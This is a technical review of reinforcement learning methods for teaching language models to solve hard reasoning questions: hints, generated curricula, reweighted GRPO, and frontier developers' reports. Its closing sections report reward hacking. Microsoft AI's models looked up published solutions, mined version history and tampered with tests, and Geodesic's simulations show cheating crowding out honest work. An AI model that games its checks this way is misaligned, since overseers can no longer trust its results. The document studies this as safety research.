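A model may fail to learn a hard question because it never answers it correctly, the training set has no easier questions that lead up to it, training gives too little weight to its rare correct answers, or the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Researchers have developed methods to address each of these. Methods that give the model outside help, such as part of a written solution, produced the largest gains in coverage. Methods that only change how a model learns from its own answers require fewer resources, but in the experiments below they mostly prevented losses of coverage.

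### Ruling out a short answer limit

Some questions look hard only because the model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MagicBeanStalk* with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a set of mathematics questions with most of the easiest removed. They counted a question as hard if the model failed it in all eight attempts. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens per answer reduced the share of hard questions from 33.1% to 10.6%.

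Chance explains part of the drop, because eight new attempts at the old limit would also have solved some of these questions. Even so, the first thing to check is whether the model just needs a higher length limit. Longer answers use more compute per rollout, but they require no new data and no teacher.

### When every rollout is wrong

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout is wrong. Qu and colleagues tried to fix this by making rollouts more varied on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They added a reward for higher entropy in one run and loosened the clipping limit in another. Neither change made more problems solvable than ordinary GRPO did, and entropy rose sharply in both runs.

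Hints work better because a model is much less likely to write a complete solution than either half of it. If the model gets each half right 1% of the time, it writes the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts. When a hint gives it the first half, it finishes the solution about once in 100 attempts.

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), takes its hints from human-written solutions:

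1. The model attempts each hard problem with openings of different lengths from the written solution. The researchers keep the shortest opening that leads to a correct answer. If none does, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. They put the opening into the prompt and instruct the model to continue from there.
3. GRPO trains the model on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening.

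GRPO trains the model only on text that the model writes itself, not on the human-written words. Each arrow in the table goes from the result after training without hints to the result after training with them. The model received no hints during testing. HMMT is a mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

| Training problems | Accuracy on hard problems (%) | Pass@16 on hard problems (%) | Pass@16 on HMMT 2025 (%) |
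|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 → 15.5 | 32.9 → 42.5 | 63.8 → 67.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 → 14.3 | 23.8 → 38.9 | 62.8 → 67.2 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 → 14.0 | 25.1 → 36.4 | 60.1 → 70.4 |

Hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. The easy problems had hindered progress on the hard ones, and hints removed most of this effect, presumably because the model now produced correct rollouts on the hard problems from the start.

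The hard problems in the table are the training problems, so the model may partly have learned those particular solutions. The HMMT results are better evidence of a general improvement. On the easier AIME 2025, hints made little difference once the training set included easy problems. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether POPE taught the model to solve any problem that the base model could not have solved in several hundred attempts.

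When the researchers told the model not to repeat or mention the steps it had been given, it did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them. Going back over the given steps seems to help the model learn to reach them unaided, which may explain why it keeps the ability when the hints are removed.

Fine-tuning the model to imitate complete human solutions worked much worse. It brought accuracy on the hard problems to only 2.0% and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. POPE needs the same human solutions, and 128 long attempts at each candidate problem to find the hard ones.

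In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of hints by including a control run on the same data without them. They began with 26,000 questions that a small model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and used the beginnings of DeepSeek-R1's solutions as hints. They trained Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger model of similar size, for 100 updates with the first half of each solution and then for 1,900 updates with the first quarter.

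Giving the model half of a solution as a hint made most of the questions too easy. The model solved 17,741 of them in all eight attempts, compared with 6,391 without a hint. The researchers therefore trained only on questions that the model still failed at least half the time. A final stage without any hints brought no further gain.

Average accuracy on five mathematics tests, all taken without hints, rose from 53.1% to 60.4% after training without hints and to 63.3% after training with them. Training with hints needed only about half as many updates to match the run without them. Coverage also rose, as the number of AIME 2024 and 2025 questions that the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from 11 to 5, and the model still solved every question it had solved before. If training had no effect, all six changes would be gains only about one time in 64.

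In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) trained only on questions that a model could not solve. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems (about 7%). After 1,200 updates of ordinary GRPO on the full set, it still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of the 147.

A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions. With the first quarter of a solution as a hint, the small model solved 34.0% of the 147 problems within eight attempts, compared with 2.2% without one. Zhu and Han then selected 128 problems that the teacher had solved, and withdrew the hints separately for each problem with a method called Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC):

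1. Each problem has a maximum hint length, which starts at the full solution.
2. Whenever the problem comes up, the program draws a random number of steps between zero and the maximum, and the model writes eight answers with that hint.
3. If at least half the answers are correct, the number drawn becomes the new maximum. Failures never raise it again.

By the end of training, about 60% of the prompts contained no hint.

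| Training | Average accuracy, nine tests (%) | Pass@256, 90 AIME questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.8 | 57.8 |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems | 44.3 | 60.0 |
| MFC on 128 problems | 47.3 | 70.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's 128 solutions | 39.8 | – |

Accuracy and coverage both rose, and the gain in coverage over the base model was about 11 questions. A model with 0.6 billion parameters also had a pass@256 ten points higher after MFC than after GRPO. Both methods used the same amount of training compute, but finding the unsolved problems took another 128,000 answers, about a tenth as many as the model generated during training.

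The comparison cannot separate the effect of the hints from that of the choice of problems, because the GRPO run used a different training set. Qu and colleagues' model improved on hard problems even without hints when they trained it only on such problems.

### Writing questions of the right difficulty

Developers can also write new questions that need the same techniques as a hard question but that the model can solve, instead of adding hints to the original. Lu and colleagues found that existing collections contain few suitable questions for a strong model. Of 78,000 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b solved about 81% in all eight attempts and 6% in none. Only 12% could contribute to a GRPO update. DAPO's filtering avoids wasting updates on the rest, but it also discards the hard problems.

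Lu and colleagues tested whether the model was missing particular techniques. For each of 98 hard problems, they put one simpler problem and its solution in the prompt. The model then solved 78 of the hard problems at least once, and its average accuracy on them rose from zero to 46.9%.

Their method, MagicBeanStalk, uses this idea to produce training questions:

1. A teacher model solves a hard problem and breaks it into at most three easier ones. It repeats this with the easier problems, up to three levels deep.
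2. The researchers keep a breakdown only if seeing the easier problems and their solutions helps at least one weaker model solve the problem above them.
3. The teacher writes harder variants of the simplest problems and combines them, level by level, into new problems with the same structure as the original.
4. The researchers keep a new problem if the model they want to train solves it in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct answer inside the token limit.

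The method produced at least one usable question for 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times. Asking a teacher directly for variations did so for 43.8%.

The next table compares models trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The first two columns of results give average accuracy on eight tests, and the last gives accuracy on 47 especially hard competition problems.

| Training questions | 16,000 tokens (%) | 32,000 tokens (%) | Hard problems, 32,000 tokens (%) |
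|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 75.9 | 16.2 |
| Existing questions of suitable difficulty | 67.1 | 72.0 | 18.9 |
| Direct variations | 66.4 | 75.6 | 20.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 | 27.1 |

Much of the improvement on the eight tests came from learning to finish within the length limit. The trained model's lead over the base model shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5 when both could write longer answers. The short limit cannot explain the result on the 47 hard problems, where the lead was still 10.9 points.

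The trained model also solved 25.0% of the original hard problems at least once in eight attempts, although they were not in its training set. The base model solved 9.5% on a second try, so chance accounts for more than a third of the apparent recovery. A model trained on direct variations solved 23.2%, which suggests that the elaborate procedure matters less for these problems than for new ones. Eight attempts give little evidence about coverage at large *k*.

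MagicBeanStalk is expensive because it uses five strong teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and tests every candidate question repeatedly. Some of its reference answers are also wrong. Three other models checked 150 of the mathematics questions, and all three rejected the reference answer for 8% of them.

A curriculum can instead choose among existing questions, without a teacher. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tests this by repeatedly measuring a model's success rate on GSM8K questions and letting only those with success rates in a chosen range affect the updates. One version always used questions of medium difficulty. The other moved through five ranges, from easy to hard.

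Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 64.5% with medium questions throughout, 65.9% when training moved on to the next harder range, and 64.1% when it went one range further. The 1.4-point gain is larger than the spread between runs, which was at most 0.8 points, but three runs are few. Because the ranges came in a fixed order, the later drop could also be due to longer training. The method needs extra answers to keep its difficulty estimates up to date.

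### When training misses rare correct answers

A question can produce both right and wrong rollouts and still teach the model nothing about a rare correct method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let *p* be the question's success rate and τ the part of it that comes from the rare method. The probability that a group of *G* rollouts is mixed but does not include the rare method is

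(1 − τ)^*G* − (*p* − τ)^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

The first term is the probability that the rare method is absent. The other two subtract the cases where all rollouts are correct or all are wrong. With *p* = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the probability is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Medium-sized groups are therefore the most likely to reinforce common methods while missing rare ones.

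Losing a rare method does little harm on a question that the model can solve in another way. The loss matters when a different question needs that method, as some Minerva questions needed code. But losing rare methods cannot be the only cause of lost coverage, because GRPO also lowered pass@k in a maze experiment where each maze had only one accepted path.

F-GRPO reduces the influence of questions that the model already solves often. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

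(1 − *k*/*G*)^γ,

where *k* is the number of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. A group with one correct rollout in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%.

In large groups with γ = 0.5, F-GRPO weights a gain in *p* by 1/√*p*, which for hard questions is almost the same as GRPO's weight. F-GRPO therefore removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to questions the model has nearly mastered, but doesn't increase the weight on hard questions.

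Plyusov and colleagues compared several versions of training with Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Rollouts per question | Accuracy (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

With eight rollouts, F-GRPO improved both accuracy and coverage over GRPO without extra compute, and matched the coverage of GRPO with 32 rollouts. But this only restored coverage to the base model's level. Lowering the learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points of coverage, so most of the benefit may come from changing the model less. GRPO with two rollouts had the highest coverage in the table, but its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than F-GRPO's.

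Adding the new weights raised pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, by 3.9 points on average. With CISPO, another relative of GRPO, the weights brought the Qwen model to 76.8%, above the base model, but CISPO had already reached 73.2% without them.

Training directly on pass@k favours low success rates much more strongly. The weight on a gain in *p* is the slope of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is

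*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1).

At *k* = 8, this is about 7.5 for a question with *p* = 0.01 and 0.06 for one with *p* = 0.5. Training therefore gives little weight to making the model more reliable on questions it already solves half the time, which may protect its coverage.

However, when Qu and colleagues trained a model on their hard problems with a pass@k reward, it was less accurate and could solve fewer problems than with ordinary training, and larger values of *k* made the results worse. They attribute this to the lack of correct rollouts, and suggest that the pass@k reward also narrows the difference between correct and incorrect rollouts, which slows learning when correct ones are rare. The experiment used extremely hard problems, so it does not rule out a benefit on questions that the model occasionally solves.

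### When the model lacks the knowledge

Hints help only if the model can continue from them. If it lacks a necessary theorem or technique, it may first have to learn it from worked solutions. For this reason, ReLIFT (2025) interleaves reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the hardest questions.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a similar combination in three rounds. Each round had three steps:

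1. The model wrote three sets of 256 answers to every training question, and the researchers recorded how many attempts it needed for its first correct answer.
2. They chose ten questions that took slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out of reach at 256. A teacher model wrote solutions that included self-checks and alternative approaches, and the model trained on these 20 solutions.
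3. GRPO then trained the model on questions from a suitable range of difficulty.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Average accuracy also rose for every model. The models received no help during testing.

In 538 cases, one of the five base models failed a test question in all 256 attempts. After training, the models could solve 226 of these. The total fell only to 350, so the models must also have stopped solving 38 questions they had solved before, but chance cannot explain so many more gains than losses.

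However, the base models' scores were suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 0% on AIME 2024 and solved only 23.3% of the questions when given 256 attempts at each. In *QuestA*, Li and colleagues cite an official accuracy of 76.0% for a model of the same name. Short answer limits or formatting problems may have lowered the base models' scores, in which case some of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR also gave a higher pass@256 than the new method on two of the three tests.

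There are few worked solutions, but finding the right questions for them takes a lot of computation. Three rounds of sampling require 2,304 answers per training question before any reinforcement learning begins.

Cai and colleagues saw a benefit from fine-tuning on only 20 solutions, whereas Qu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human solutions before reinforcement learning made hardly any more hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues' teacher wrote in a style closer to a reasoning model's own, which may be why its solutions were more useful. However, they also changed the choice of questions and the number of training rounds, so their main comparison does not show how much the 20 solutions contributed.

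### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning

Better results on a test without hints show that the model has learned something, but not that it discovered the solutions through reinforcement learning. POPE, QuestA and MFC all show the model part of a solution that it would rarely or never have found on its own. Their gains in coverage therefore do not contradict the finding that ordinary RLVR often does not increase coverage.

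The written solutions do not account for all of the improvement either. Models trained only to imitate them improved much less in Zhu and Han's experiment, and got worse on AIME in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning used the same information to build an ability that the models could apply to other problems.

MagicBeanStalk transfers less of the teacher's knowledge because, during reinforcement learning, the model receives the new questions without the teacher's solutions and has to work out the reasoning itself. The teacher still determines which techniques the model practises and supplies the answers used for checking.

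The gains from F-GRPO and the staged GSM8K curriculum come entirely from reinforcement learning, since neither method uses a teacher, but they are much smaller. QuestA gives the most direct estimate of how much reinforcement learning and outside help each contribute. Of its 10.1-point gain in accuracy, reinforcement learning without hints produced 7.3 points, and the hints added 2.8. Outside help seems to matter more for coverage, but there is no equally clear estimate of its share.

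## Whether results from small open models carry over to frontier training

Most experiments on coverage used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and trained them briefly on mathematics. Developers of much larger models have published little comparable evidence. Their 2026 results are more favourable to reinforcement learning, because success within several attempts rose along with accuracy. But their training runs also used different tasks and far more training questions, and they mostly tested small values of *k*, so model size may not explain the difference.

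### Coverage in developers' own reports

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor, a code editor company, continued pretraining the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. During reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score in *K* attempts rose on tasks outside the training set. Cursor concludes that training improved coverage and did not just reweight solutions the model already had.

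The text doesn't give a value for *K*, which matters because reweighting also raises the best score when *K* is small. If training raises a task's success rate from 5% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 34% to 83%, even though the model could already solve the task before training.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily during reinforcement learning, which Meta takes as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing diversity. However, these curves come from the training questions, and the post reports only accuracy for questions outside the training set.

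In *KARL* (2026), Databricks trained the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. For a version trained to write biomedical reports, training raised the average best score at every number of attempts up to 16. After three rounds of training, its average best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's in 16. Databricks takes this as evidence that the trained model could solve problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. But the scores are averaged across problems, and each report earns partial credit for the required facts it contains, so they do not show that any particular problem went from unsolved to solved.

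Databricks also followed individual questions on a different search task. Of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, 37.2% were solved in some attempts after training, even though Databricks had left all such questions out of the training data. Chance could explain much of this. A question with a 3% success rate has a 61% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts, and a 39% chance of being solved at least once in another 16 without any training. No question that the base model always solved fell to zero, but the questions it rarely solves are the most at risk of doing so.

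Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes thousands of updates to a model with about a trillion parameters, but its training curves show only accuracy. Its method filters out questions the model rarely solves. The model writes 16 answers to a question and continues to 128 if between 5% and 80% of them are correct. The update includes the question only if between 10% and 80% of the 128 answers are correct. A question with a success rate of 1% would need at least 13 correct answers, which practically never happens. Such questions contribute nothing until training on other questions has made the model better at them.

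### Size, type of task and amount of data

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on tasks with many rounds of interaction, small models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. This held for models with four and eight billion parameters, for GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm, and for both a grid-world game and programming. The type of task may therefore explain more of the difference from the mathematics results than model size does.

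Long tasks leave more room for improvement because an attempt succeeds only if many steps go well. In *KARL*, for example, the model has to summarise its earlier searches whenever its history grows too long. Databricks tested this skill separately by having one model search and another write the summaries. The table shows the scores on a difficult search test.

| Model that searches | Base model writes summaries | Trained model writes summaries |
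|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the summariser raised the base model's score by 0.10, compared with 0.02 for replacing only the searcher. So most of the gain came from better summarising, a skill that single-answer mathematics tests do not measure.

The amount of data may matter too. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, most of the loss of coverage came after accuracy had nearly stopped rising, while the model kept training on the same questions. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice and chose harder tasks more often late in the run. Microsoft AI had more than five million science and mathematics problems and kept adjusting its clipping limit to hold the model's entropy near a target. Any of these practices could protect coverage, but confirming that would require a comparison with a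 run that lacks them.

The same training can affect different models differently. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on mathematics, Qwen went from solving 23 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions within 1,024 attempts to solving 25, while Gemma went from 20 to 18. Chance could account for changes this small. The training data may also matter. Of 377 programming problems, Qwen solved 238 before training, 240 after training on mathematics, and 228 after training on mathematics and code.

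### What high scores at large *k* imply

Some critics of the Tsinghua comparison point out that laboratories publish their reasoning models' scores with thousands of attempts, which would be odd if their base models did better with the same number. One of their examples, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reports results on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A version of o1 specialised for programming scored 213 out of 600 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000. The later o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,024 answers per problem.

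o3 therefore did more than make the earlier model's solutions more reliable. But both models had gone through reinforcement learning, and o3 also had newer training data. OpenAI gives no base-model score with 10,000 submissions, so the critics' argument depends on the assumption that the company would have noticed and mentioned a better one.

By late 2026, the strongest systems had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Such results cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because they also depend on pretraining, tools and the computation spent on each problem. Alpöge also guided the approach, according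 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

### How much a pass-or-fail result can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect less from reinforcement learning as tasks get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model can learn from per token it processes. In pretraining, each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the run. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and at most a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that writes a million.

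A result carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of *p*, it carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 0.47 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.08 at *p* = 0.01. Hard questions therefore provide little information per rollout as well as few correct answers. Microsoft AI's filter removes the questions whose results would be the most predictable.

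Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would raise them for reinforcement learning. Some bits are also more useful than others. It takes many bits to specify the exact wording of a careless internet comment, but those bits are of little use, whereas success or failure on a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning, even though the correctness rewards for its 5.3 million rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. This is easier to understand if the model already had many of the necessary skills, because selecting one method out of a thousand takes only about ten bits, far fewer than teaching it a large body of new facts would take.

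Results on factual questions fit this explanation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that models recalled facts clearly better after reinforcement learning when given up to 64 attempts, but that their lead over the same models before training narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly made stored facts easier to recall.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow skills in depth and will bring fewer unexpected abilities in other areas than pretraining did. The evidence is mixed. Microsoft AI found that training on science and mathematics helped with software tasks, but training on software and other tool-based tasks did not affect performance in science and mathematics. At Databricks, training only on biomedical reports raised the score on an encyclopaedia search test from 45.9 to 50.8.

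Others doubt that the argument is much of a guide to future progress. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes at first agreeing with Ord, then finding the continuing success of reinforcement learning hard to reconcile with the calculation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to a related claim, that performance rises slowly as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning, by objecting that the data are thin and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however much computation they used at inference. Testing that claim would require base-model results at very large *k*.

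### Repeated sampling as an early warning

If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes reliable, evaluators can look for dangerous abilities before that happens. Even one genuine success in many attempts is a warning. If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, its success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is about 0.3% for 1,000 attempts.

A complete lack of successes is less reassuring, since Sun and colleagues' model failed every Manufactoria puzzle in 128 attempts before training and solved all of them afterwards. An evaluator could also miss an ability on long tasks, because a model that often gets each step right may still almost never get them all right.

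Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing the steps separately, starting the model partway through a task, or measuring partial progress. In the Manufactoria experiment, the share of test cases passed rose hundreds of updates before the model reliably wrote complete solutions. But tests on the earlier model cannot reveal knowledge it later gains from another model's answers.

Testing only the trained model can also miss abilities. After training, Zhou and Li's model stopped using some openings that had led to solutions, but when given them, it completed about half of its attempts correctly. A user could bring back a dangerous ability in the same way, so evaluators have reason to test the model before and after reinforcement learning.

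### Which of several strategies a model keeps

Training may reward several ways of doing a task equally, and the one that a model uses most often at the start can crowd out the others. The AI safety research group Geodesic illustrated this in 2026 with a toy model that chooses among three actions. Two earn the same reward and the third earns less. Each action has a score, which a softmax converts into a probability, and training changes the score of action *i* at the speed

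π*ᵢ* (*Rᵢ* − *R̄*),

where π*ᵢ* is the action's probability, *Rᵢ* its reward and *R̄* the average reward. The two better actions have the same advantage, so the more probable one gains faster and its lead keeps growing.

Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the model starts by choosing the first two 20% and 10% of the time. When it has learned to choose one of those two 99% of the time, the equation gives them shares of about 92% and 7%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, although both actions are equally good.

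In Geodesic's simulations, when the two actions started out equally likely, chance in the first few samples could steer a run towards either one. The outcomes varied more with small batches and a high learning rate.

This matters for safety if one of the strategies is cheating. Geodesic also simulated a case in which honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always earns the reward. When both start equally likely, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts rare enough, the model usually learns honest work first but switches to cheating with enough further training. Making cheating less likely before training therefore only delays it, whereas removing the reward for cheating changes the outcome.

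Microsoft AI took the second approach in its programming tasks. Its models had searched for published solutions online, looked for them in the code's version history, and tampered with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted later versions of the code, and restored the test files before grading.

The reward may also fail to distinguish between motives. In another of Geodesic's examples, an aligned and a misaligned motive produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. The initial balance between the two motives determines how the model behaves in those new situations, and an evaluator would have to test the model there to see the difference.

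Geodesic warns that these examples do not prove that language models learn in the same way. The toy model has only one task, so it leaves out how one question influences another. Zhao and colleagues, however, provide some evidence from real models. During reinforcement learning, their language models converged on a single answer format, usually the one that worked best, so a format's success mattered as well as how common it was at the start.
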